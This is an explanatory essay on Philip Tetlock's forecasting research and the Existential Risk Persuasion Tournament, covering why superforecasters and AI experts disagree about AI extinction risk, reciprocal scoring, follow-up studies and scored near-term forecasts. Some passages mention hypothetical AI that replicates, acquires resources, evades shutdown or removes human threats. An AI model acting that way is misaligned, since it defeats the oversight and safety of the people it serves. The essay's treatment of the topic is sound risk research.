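# Philip Tetlock on why superforecasters and experts disagree about AI extinction risk

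## How far apart were the two groups, and how was the gap measured?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting contest that ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants estimated how likely artificial intelligence, nuclear war, disease and other causes were to kill a large part of humanity, or almost all of it, by 2100. They then spent months trying to change one another's minds. About half were superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within about two years. The rest were domain experts recruited for their knowledge of a particular risk. By the end, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%.

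Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran the tournament. He made his name with long studies of expert judgment, which showed that political specialists' foresight was often limited. He brought these studies together in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He and his colleagues later entered a forecasting competition funded by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, with a large pool of volunteers. The top 2% of those volunteers became the first superforecasters. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, they beat the other research teams by 35–72% in accuracy.

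That record comes from questions with answers a year or two away. In the summer of 2021, Tetlock and Ezra Karger, an economist who is now FRI's research director, applied for a grant to try questions about much longer periods. The philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*, and COVID-19 had drawn attention to pandemics. But Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that he and Tetlock could find no systematic survey of what a large group of people thought about such risks.

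### Recruitment, teams and prizes

The call for participants, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament* (2022), went out in the name of Tetlock's research team. The organisers looked for experts by writing to people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and by asking their own contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied, and research assistants sorted them by publications and work history. FRI took more AI experts than climate experts because there were more questions about AI than about climate change. Karger calls the resulting group a convenience sample.

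There were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. A post that Rose Hadshar wrote with FRI swaps these numbers, but the table of AI forecasts in the same post counts 88 superforecasters, so there can't have been only 80. Only about 30 of the experts were AI specialists, and the 3% figure is the median of 29 answers.

The tournament had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, without seeing anyone else's.
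2. Participants joined teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts from all the risk areas, and revised their forecasts.
3. FRI merged the teams so that superforecasters and experts argued directly with each other, and everyone revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and made its last changes.

Participants did all of this in writing on an online platform. They gave reasons for their forecasts at every stage and wrote more than five million words in total. Everyone answered the core questions about extinction and catastrophe. Each person also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

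FRI rewarded persuasion as well as accuracy. Teammates voted on who had written the most useful comments and explanations, and the winners received cash. This was meant to encourage people to share their best arguments with those who disagreed with them.

The organisers spent about six months on definitions, because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered anything from annoyance to human extinction. In the XPT, extinction means a human population below 5,000, and catastrophe means the death of more than 10% of humans within five years. Both definitions depend only on how many people die or survive, so they exclude a future in which people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs to machines. Hadshar warns that Ord's estimate for AI, 10% by 2120, is not directly comparable with the XPT numbers because it covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential and runs twenty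 years longer.

### Paying for forecasts about 2100

Short-run questions were not especially hard to score. FRI set aside money for bonuses in 2024 and 2030, to be calculated with a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payout when they report what they really believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave 70% to an event that then happened would get a penalty of 0.09, compared with 0.36 for one who gave it 40%.

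Paying forecasters a bonus for accuracy doesn't work for questions about extinction by 2100. Few people will work harder today for a small bonus due in 78 years, and if humanity does go extinct, nobody will be alive to pay or receive it.

Tetlock and three co-authors proposed a way round the problem in *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021). Organisers split forecasters with strong track records into independent groups and ask each person to predict the other group's median forecast. The prize shrinks with the square of the distance between the prediction and that median. Nobody has to wait for the event, so teams can learn "in days, not decades" how well they predicted each other (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*).

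In the XPT, each participant gave three numbers on a long-run question: their own belief, and their predictions of what the superforecasters and the experts in that field would say. In an invented example, the superforecasters' median is 0.4% and the experts' is 3%.

| | Own belief | Predicts superforecasters | Predicts experts | Squared errors, added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 5% | 1% | 4% | 0.36 + 1 = 1.36 |
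| Lee | 0.2% | 0.5% | 6% | 0.01 + 9 = 9.01 |

Dana wins the larger bonus. The calculation doesn't include Dana's own 5% or Lee's 0.2%. The bonus rewards knowing how other people think, which FRI calls intersubjective accuracy.

*Reciprocal Scoring* uses game theory to argue that predicting other people's opinions can tell us about the truth. Suppose three forecasters must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and they win a prize only if their answers match. They could all write 0 without thinking, all write 100 million after a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. Each of these outcomes is stable, since anyone who departs from the shared answer loses the prize. But if one forecaster always does the modelling, and the other two know that someone in the group does, their best strategy is to do it too, provided everyone expects careful people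 to reach the same conclusion.

That last condition is demanding, and it looks doubtful for AI risk. Superforecasters and experts read each other's arguments for months and their forecasts still differed by a factor of eight, so a participant had little reason to expect that careful work would lead everyone to the same number. Karger and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. A forecaster who thinks the other group is biased has a motive to copy the bias, and one who has private information has a motive to leave it out. Their remedies are to use people with good track records and to make teams large enough that someone on the other side probably has the same information.

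There is some evidence that the method works on questions with known answers. Karger and colleagues randomly assigned about 1,500 members of the public to three groups. The first got no reward for accuracy, the second earned money under a proper scoring rule, and the third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The second and third groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the group with no reward for accuracy. But the questions were short-run, and nobody can yet run the same test on forecasts for 2100.

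Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that XPT participants received no reward for their own beliefs about the long-run risks, and that FRI's report relies mainly on those beliefs. So the incentives that Hadshar's post lists among the differences between the XPT and ordinary expert surveys did not apply to the well-known 0.38% and 3% figures, which are what people said they thought after months of discussion.

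### The numbers

These are the median forecasts for AI, as Hadshar reports them:

| Outcome | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The gap between the two groups looks small in percentage points but large as a ratio. For extinction by 2100, the experts' figure is 2.6 percentage points higher than the superforecasters', which makes it about eight times as high. For extinction by 2030, the difference is smaller, at about 0.02 percentage points, but the ratio is larger, with the experts' figure 200 times as high.

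Karger thinks the right measure depends on the use. A cost-benefit analysis multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, so the ratio between two forecasts is also the ratio between their expected losses. With eight billion people alive, a 3% chance of extinction means 240 million expected deaths, and a 0.38% chance means about 30 million. Going from 50% to 60% is a bigger change in percentage points, but it raises the expected loss by only a fifth. Percentage points matter more to someone with a threshold. A government that wanted the risk of an AI catastrophe below 5% would have a great deal to do if the experts are right at 12%, but would already have met its target if the superforecasters are right at 2%.

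The ratio depends on numbers well below 1%, where people's answers are least stable. When FRI surveyed the public, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%. After FRI showed respondents a list of rare events with known probabilities and asked them again, the median fell to one in 30 million. Karger said in 2024 that FRI had not yet tried this on superforecasters or experts. Both groups should be more comfortable with small probabilities than the public is, but how much more is unknown.

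FRI also asked about extinction and catastrophe from all causes together, and here the expert figure is the median across experts in every field. Side by side, the forecasts for 2100 look like this:

| By 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Gap in points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction, AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Extinction, nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% | 0.4 | 7 |
| Extinction, all causes | 1% | 6% | 5 | 6 |
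| Catastrophe, AI | 2.13% | 12% | 9.9 | 5.6 |
| Catastrophe, all causes | 9% | 20% | 11 | 2.2 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that AI divided the groups more than any other topic, measured in percentage points. Measured as a ratio, their disagreement about extinction from nuclear war was nearly as large. The percentage-point gap was much larger for AI because both groups thought AI was the most likely cause of extinction, and a similar ratio between higher estimates gives a larger absolute difference. The experts did not give higher estimates for every risk. For natural causes such as asteroid strikes, where there are historical records, both groups' medians were about 0.004%.

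People often confuse the all-causes figures with the AI figures. Karger himself, comparing the XPT with FRI's 2023 follow-up study on AI in the 2024 interview, gave the AI extinction forecasts as 6% and 1%, which are the numbers for all causes. The mistake is easy to make because 6% was also the AI experts' median at the start of the tournament, before any discussion.

The AI experts' forecast fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved, from 5.5 percentage points to 2.6, entirely because the experts lowered their forecast; the superforecasters moved further away from them. The experts' forecast went from twelve times the superforecasters' to eight times. Karger put little weight on the change, partly because news during those months could have moved people as much as argument did. FRI wrote in 2023 that few minds had changed, even among the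 most active participants. The journal version, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), with Tetlock as last author, also concludes that neither side materially moved the other.

Tetlock also co-authored the full 2023 report, *Forecasting Existential Risks*, whose abstract ends with two open questions. The first, a practical one, is why the superforecasters were so unmoved by the experts' much higher estimates of AI extinction risk, and the experts by the superforecasters' lower ones. The second, which he and his co-authors considered more puzzling scientifically, is why rational forecasters with a financial incentive to persuade each other did not converge after months of debate.

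## Why did months of argument change so few minds?

Tetlock appears to have said very little about either question in his own name. *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* (Matthews, 2023), a Vox article on the results released in July 2023, quoted Karger on the subject, not Tetlock. "When you're trying to answer unresolvable questions, there isn't that much persuasion," Karger said.

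At a Harvard Kennedy School conference in June 2026, Tetlock spoke about hindsight bias and about experts who prefer phrases like "a distinct possibility", which can mean anything from 20% to 80% (Harvard Kennedy School, 2026). He said high-status forecasters have little reason to give numbers, because the best they can do is tie and they lose standing if they are wrong. He also thought AI might soon forecast as well as the best humans. None of the reported remarks concerned extinction or the XPT. As far as the public record shows, Tetlock has explained the stalemate only in work he co-authored.

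The most detailed answer comes from *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, published in March 2024 by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. Josh Rosenberg is FRI's chief executive, and Tetlock is the last of the seven authors. The researchers ran an adversarial collaboration, a study in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. They considered four explanations for the disagreement: the two sides hadn't engaged properly, they had different expectations for the years up to 2030, they had different expectations for the longer run, or their worldviews differed on much more than AI.

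### The 2023 follow-up

The study involved 22 people and took place in April and May 2023. The 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had all put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the XPT. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended or approved the concerned participants.

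The question was broader than the XPT's. An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which starts before 2100 and keeps either world output below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. This definition includes some futures with far more survivors than the XPT's limit of 5,000, but not one in which billions of people live under the control of machines.

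For eight weeks the participants argued on an online forum. Every two weeks each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side. They summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change their estimates. The sceptics had extra reading on AI risk, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists from DeepMind and elsewhere. The median sceptic put in 80 hours, and the median concerned participant put in 31.

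| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median, start | Median, end | Mean, start | Mean, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |

Even this small movement had little to do with the debate. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their forecasts and four lowered theirs. The sceptics' median forecast rose slightly while their mean fell, so it's hard to say that the group moved in either direction.

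### Had they simply not listened?

Rosenberg and colleagues quote two XPT participants who thought the debate had been thin. Damien Laird wrote that the teams seemed to post fewer comments and messages as the months passed. Peter McCluskey, writing on the rationalist forum LessWrong, hadn't noticed any participants with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted forgetting, after so long on LessWrong, that smart people could think recent AI advances were mostly hype, and being "unprepared to explain why I thought AI was underhyped in 2022". The blogger Scott Alexander questioned how well the participants knew the arguments.

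If the superforecasters never heard the best case for concern, we can learn little about its strength from their failure to change their minds. FRI replies that the follow-up fixed most of these faults and still produced almost no agreement. It included specialists vouched for by people worried about AI, and moderators kept the discussion going. In a survey at the end, each side listed the best arguments for both positions, and the lists matched well. Both sides could explain the skeptics' arguments that killing every human is hard and that the case for extinction is mostly theoretical. They could also explain the worried side's arguments that AI was progressing quickly, that nobody knew how to make a powerful system reliably pursue its makers' goals, and that competition might make developers careless.

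Rosenberg and colleagues call this "moderate" evidence against the engagement explanation in their summary and "strong" evidence in their conclusion. "Moderate" seems right to me for the survey alone, because they concede that there may be a deeper level of understanding than being able to summarise an argument.

The concerned group also spent less than half as much time as the sceptics, and three of its 11 members said they were dissatisfied with the other side.

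Another objection is that FRI chose its sceptics for their low estimates, from people who had already been through one long argument about AI. Their failure to change their minds can't show how an undecided person would respond to the same material. The size of the gap isn't a finding either, because it results from how FRI chose the participants.

The 1% limit wasn't extreme for a superforecaster, though. The median superforecaster in the XPT gave 0.38%, so at least half of them would have qualified. The concerned group was much less typical of AI experts. Its members started at a median of 25%, compared with 3% for the XPT's AI experts, and the broader definition probably doesn't explain the whole difference. So the study is probably a better guide to superforecasters than to AI experts. Despite this selection, it still shows that understanding the arguments doesn't always lead people to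 agree. Well-informed participants spent two months on the question, described the opposing case accurately, and finished with probabilities that differed by a factor of more than a hundred.

### What would change their minds by 2030?

Karger had hoped that concerned and sceptical forecasters in the XPT would make different predictions for 2024 or 2030, so that events would show whom to trust. But he told Matthews that "there really wasn't that much disagreement" about the next ten years.

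In the follow-up, FRI and the participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes and made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, participants gave the chance that it would happen by 2030 and their estimate of existential risk if it did. These are some of the median answers, to compare with starting estimates of 0.1% and 25%:

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
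|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator finds AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| Median XPT superforecaster puts AI extinction at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
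| US growth averages at least 4% a year | 10% | 0.1% | 25% | 25% |

The first question did most to bring the sides together. The evaluator would be METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group. FRI paired every sceptic with every concerned participant. In the median pair, "Blake" put the risk at 0.2% and "Yael" at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 points. If the evaluator finds the three abilities, Blake rises to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, which widens the gap. If 2030 passes without such a finding, Yael drops to 19.4%, Blake hardly moves, and the gap shrinks to 19.2 points.

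Together, their forecasts imply about a 22% chance of a positive finding. On FRI's logarithmic measure of disagreement, learning the answer should remove 5.35% of the gap, or about 1.2 of the 22.7 points. A simple weighted average of the two outcomes gives a reduction of about one point. By either calculation, nearly all of the disagreement would remain after answering the best question anyone found.

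A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of the risk tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. But the sceptic gives the finding only a 1% chance, so it contributes just 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.009 percentage points, to the expected change. A consistent forecaster would offset this by lowering the estimate slightly, to about 0.091%, if the finding never came. Someone who puts a risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect a more than 10% chance of later putting it at 1%, so such small numbers don't show that sceptics have closed minds.

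A positive finding would also look much more important if the medians were compared as a ratio. The concerned median would stay at about 25%, so the ratio between the two medians would fall from 250 to 25, even though the gap in percentage points would barely change.

AI agents in late 2026 are far more capable than the models of spring 2023, and they often finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The sceptics' forecast of 1% now looks low. But the question runs until 31 December 2030, and the answer will be yes only if an evaluator finds all three abilities together in models operating "in the wild".

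These conditional forecasts may be unreliable, because people may not know what would change their minds. Concerned participants mostly didn't expect new policies to change their estimates much, yet several lowered their estimates during the study because of political attention to AI. On another question, about two incidents in which AI kills large and growing numbers of people, the concerned group's median risk estimate was 37% after about ten minutes' thought and 17% in a version that allowed an hour.

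FRI kept looking for better questions. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), another paper with Tetlock as last author, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters and produced 75 questions.

### More agreement over a thousand years

Both the sceptics and the concerned group thought AI would probably become very capable this century. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. They disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045. The median sceptic's date was 2450, and three of the 11 sceptics said it would never happen.

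Sceptics expected slow progress in robotics and a long tail of important tasks that would still need people. They also thought society might hold powerful AI back. Their median estimate of the chance that it would exist by 2100 but not be widely deployed was about 20%, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

FRI then asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI: extinction, the loss of half the population, or average human well-being below 4 out of 10.

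| Period | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 7.6% | 35% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 12% | 3% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 20% | 1% |
| Any time in the next 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The columns don't add up because each figure is a separate median. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) led with the result that even some sceptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. The agreement is striking, but the list of outcomes includes some much milder than extinction, so it doesn't mean that the sceptics expect the same disaster a few centuries later.

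Besides timing, the two groups disagreed about how an advanced AI would behave. Concerned participants thought an advanced AI with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and remove threats, including people. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no good evidence that it was likely, and thought only a small share of possible goals would favour killing everyone.

One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI) online summary found the focus on extinction confusing, because they thought extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes. FRI had also asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years. The median estimates were 1% for sceptics and 32% for the concerned. The ratio between the two groups' medians is smaller than it was for extinction, but the gap in percentage points is larger, so the dispute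 isn't mainly about whether a few people would survive.

### Which claim is the extraordinary one?

Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics doubted that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, whereas the concerned group doubted that humans would keep living safely alongside something smarter than themselves, because the arrival of humans had so often driven other large mammals to extinction.

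One concerned participant, "Teshi", described the two ways of reasoning as "default-success" and "default-failure". An invented example shows how much the choice between them can change the estimate. Suppose extinction requires five things to go wrong, each with a 25% chance once the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying those chances gives about a 0.1% chance of extinction. Now suppose survival requires three things to go right, each with a 90% chance. Multiplying those gives a 73% chance of survival, which leaves a 27% chance of extinction. Neither calculation looks unreasonable on its own, and the results are close to the two groups' starting medians.

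The same split had appeared in the XPT, where FRI compared the most and least worried thirds of forecasters, whatever their profession. Their median estimates of the risk of AI extinction were 11% and about 0.1%. The most worried third tended to think it was up to the sceptics to explain why AI wasn't dangerous.

The groups also disagreed about whose judgment counted. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, while for the concerned it was whether leading alignment researchers would become less worried. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast at all if those researchers had become less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would treat a trusted person's change of mind as a sign of new evidence, rather than simply follow the crowd.

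This explanation fits the results best but is also the least tested. FRI didn't measure worldviews or try to change them, and describes its comments on them as observations. It can't explain why some people trust a long theoretical argument and others prefer to check how similar predictions have turned out.

### Honest disagreement or a search for confirmation?

If the worldview explanation is right, the disagreement could have persisted without anyone reasoning badly. Suppose both sides learn something that is twice as likely if AI is dangerous as if it isn't. By the rules of probability, a sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should move to 0.2%, and a concerned person at 25% should move to 40%. Both would have responded correctly to the same evidence, but they would be further apart in percentage points. Rosenberg and colleagues also note that the participants mostly exchanged arguments and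 saw little new evidence about AI itself.

In the 2025 journal article on the XPT, Karger and colleagues, again with Tetlock as last author, offer a less flattering account. They write that the stalemate would be puzzling if participants were methodically weighing clues about the distant future, but less so if they were people of limited rationality who looked to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely as the risk of embarrassment fell. Nobody will be able to confront participants with their scores in 2100. Tetlock's comment at Harvard about status and explicit numbers also concerned what happens when forecasters can be proved wrong, though he didn't apply it to this case.

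Karger and colleagues support their account with two findings. People who strongly believed in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried other participants were about the long run. The first finding is weak evidence, since anyone who honestly expects AI to become dangerous after 2030 would show the same pattern. The second is better evidence, because their estimates of other participants' views could be checked and were wrong. But both findings are about the people who were worried about AI, and neither explains why the superforecasters did not change their minds.

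## Which group should be trusted on a question that cannot be scored in time?

If the two groups still disagree after months of argument, an outsider may have to defer to one of them. Superforecasters have a record that few people can match. In 80,000 Hours' *Prof Tetlock on why accurate forecasting matters for everything* (2019), Tetlock said that the best forecasters were fairly well calibrated across hundreds of events that clever people had called unique. This means, roughly, that things they gave a 70% chance happened about 70% of the time. He was answering the common objection that probabilities are meaningless for one-off events such as wars and currency crises.

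People call AI extinction unique too, and the question involves more than software. An AI that set out to kill everyone would have to get past governments and armies, and a machine learning researcher has no special knowledge of how that would go. Superforecasters are used to reading specialists in many fields and deciding how much weight each argument deserves.

The case for the experts, as Karger put it in the podcast episode by Rodriguez and Harris, is that the superforecasters earned their record in ordinary times. If AI is changing so fast that only people at the frontier can follow it, we should listen to those people. Generalists have followed elections and wars for years and can check how often similar events have happened. In 2022 few of them knew AI nearly as well, and they had no obvious set of similar events to count.

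### How far does the superforecasters' record stretch?

The best-known evidence that superforecasters beat specialists is a comparison with US intelligence analysts that used a different method to produce each group's forecasts. An algorithm combined the forecasts of Tetlock's volunteers, while the analysts' forecasts came from a prediction market with little trading. When both groups used prediction markets, they did about equally well.

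The algorithm mattered a lot. Tetlock described it in EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Philip Tetlock*, a 2019 conversation at an effective altruism conference. It gave more weight to recent forecasts and to better forecasters, then pushed the average away from 50%. If several advisers with separate information all say 70%, the algorithm might produce 85%. So some of the superforecasters' famous advantage came from how their forecasts were combined. Their 0.38% for AI extinction is a plain median, without these adjustments.

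Tetlock was also cautious about long-range forecasts. He told the same audience that the longest forecasts in the IARPA tournaments covered 18 to 24 months, and most covered a year or less. He thought people could predict some things much further ahead if there was "a very strong science base for them", as scientists argue there is for climate change. When an interviewer asked whether to rely on superforecasters for questions such as how an election would affect the risk of nuclear war, Tetlock replied that superforecasting, as it was then organised, probably wasn't ready. He said experts were good at coming up with questions, but he was less sure about their answers.

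In March 2022, three months before the XPT began, Tetlock and his co-authors, including Karger, made the stronger claim that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risk, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

There isn't much older evidence to go on. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* looked at past forecasts of ten years or more and found that most were too vague to score, or hard to check, or came without probabilities. Tetlock, however, had some long-range forecasts of his own from 1988 and 1997, and in 2022 the last of the 25-year questions came due. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, compared specialists with highly educated generalists on which countries would openly become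 nuclear powers and which borders would change. These are their average Brier scores over 5, 10 and 25 years, where lower is better:

| Topic | Specialists | Generalists |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear proliferation | 0.034 | 0.057 |
| Border changes and secession | 0.097 | 0.092 |

Specialists were clearly better than generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons, but no better on questions about borders. Tetlock and colleagues had expected specialists to exaggerate the dangers that made their field important. The proliferation experts did overestimate the spread of nuclear weapons, but by less than the generalists did. When they gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the generalists. This is a reason not to dismiss AI experts' warnings as career self-interest.

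Tetlock and colleagues think the difference between the topics may come from the underlying science, because the engineering of a bomb is much better understood than the politics of secession. By that standard, AI extinction is a mixed case, since the question of what AI systems will be able to do may be more like the nuclear questions, but whether people will lose control of them looks more like the border questions.

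The study is too small to be strong evidence. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The generalists were not superforecasters. Participants also had to answer in steps of ten percentage points, and 65% of their answers were zero. Forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would both have been rounded to zero.

In 1997, proliferation experts put the chance of nuclear war within 25 years at 11% on average, against 18% for the other forecasters, and they scored better because no war came. Had one come, they would have scored worse. Tetlock and colleagues expect sudden disasters to "topple top forecasters" whenever informed opinion has dismissed a risk more than the public has. For such risks they recommend logarithmic scoring, where the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If AI did cause extinction,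 the Brier penalties for forecasts of 0.38% and 3% would be nearly the same, at 0.99 and 0.94, while the logarithmic penalties would be 5.6 and 3.5.

Even in 2100, though, humanity's survival would be little evidence of which group had been right, whatever scoring rule was used. Suppose someone thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 0.38% or 3%. If AI has not caused human extinction by 2100, that person should raise their probability for the superforecasters' figure, 0.38%, only from 50% to 50.7%.

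Relying on AI forecasters instead raises the same difficulty. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, but that researchers still need to learn how quickly their skill declines on other kinds of questions.

### Who agreed to take part?

The experts in the XPT were an unusual group. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out at a much higher rate, 51% compared with 19%. Spending months debating human extinction with strangers is fairly normal for superforecasters but not for working scientists, so the scientists who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas, including the idea that AI could kill everyone.

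It's hard to say how much this raised the experts' estimates. The 42% covers experts in every field, not only AI. People can also go to a meetup because they already worry about AI on their own and want to meet others who do.

Karger pointed out that selection could also work the other way. The most worried experts may have been too busy trying to reduce the risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them. Three superforecasters told him they wouldn't join because they thought the experts were wrong. If others felt the same, the superforecasters who took part were more worried than superforecasters in general, and the true gap is wider than the one FRI measured.

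Karger was not too concerned about the expert sample, because its estimates were close to those in earlier surveys of experts. That is only partly reassuring, because those surveys also relied on volunteers, and a large survey of AI researchers in 2022 had a response rate of 17%.

### The forecasts that have come due

By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers. In September 2025 FRI published the scores in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that chance could easily produce. On average, individual forecasters did not beat a simple rule that assumed nothing would change, or one that extended the current trend.

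On AI there was a difference. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*:

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
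| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on all four outcomes, though they did not expect these results either. The outcomes aren't really independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, and someone who didn't foresee that would probably get all four wrong.

On the climate questions, both groups expected too much progress in green technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. The experts expected faster technical progress than the superforecasters in both fields, and they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. They may have understood AI better, or they may just expect more from technology.

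Spending on AI fits the same pattern. The superforecasters' median forecast for the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, and the experts' was $65 million. In September 2024, Karger said he thought both forecasts would prove too low, especially the superforecasters'.

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked back over 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI progress the most. Experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July.

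Todd also gives an example that counts against deferring to experts. In December 2024, the median forecast among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, until about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026. Todd's review is less systematic than FRI's scoring, since he chose the forecasts himself and was also grading his own, but the direction of the errors is clear.

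### Why don't these misses settle the question?

All this makes it reasonable to trust the experts more on how fast AI will improve. It doesn't follow that they should be trusted more on extinction, because the two groups disagreed more about AI's consequences than about its abilities. In the XPT, the median expert expected advanced AI in 2046 and the median superforecaster in 2060, which isn't a huge difference. But experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in some year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Events haven't yet contradicted the superforecasters on AI's consequences. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none.

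FRI also checked whether the more accurate participants were more or less worried about long-run risks, and found that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of those risks were all close to zero. Karger had expected an unclear result. He compared the problem to looking at the start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where people who disagree completely about its end can make similar forecasts for next year.

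In his 2019 talk, Tetlock suggested linking near events to distant ones by asking experts to list milestones and estimate how much more likely each would be if the world were heading for the distant outcome. He thought a computer's victory over the world Go champion in 2016 made an AI-driven industrial revolution only "a little bit" more likely. The strongest milestones he showed were about 2.5 times as likely in a world heading for the outcome. If the recent surprises were equally strong evidence for AI extinction, a superforecaster at 0.38% should move to about 0.9%, still well short of 3%.

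The superforecasters' own answers point to a similar number. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, had arrived by 2070. It also asked about a world in which output had jumped by more than 15% in a year by then. The medians below come only from people who answered this survey, so the starting figures are slightly lower than the headline ones:

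| Extinction by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts | Ratio | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI extinction, no condition | 0.225% | 2% | 8.9 | 1.8 |
| If AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 | 5 |
| If output jumps by 2070 | 1% | 3% | 3 | 2 |

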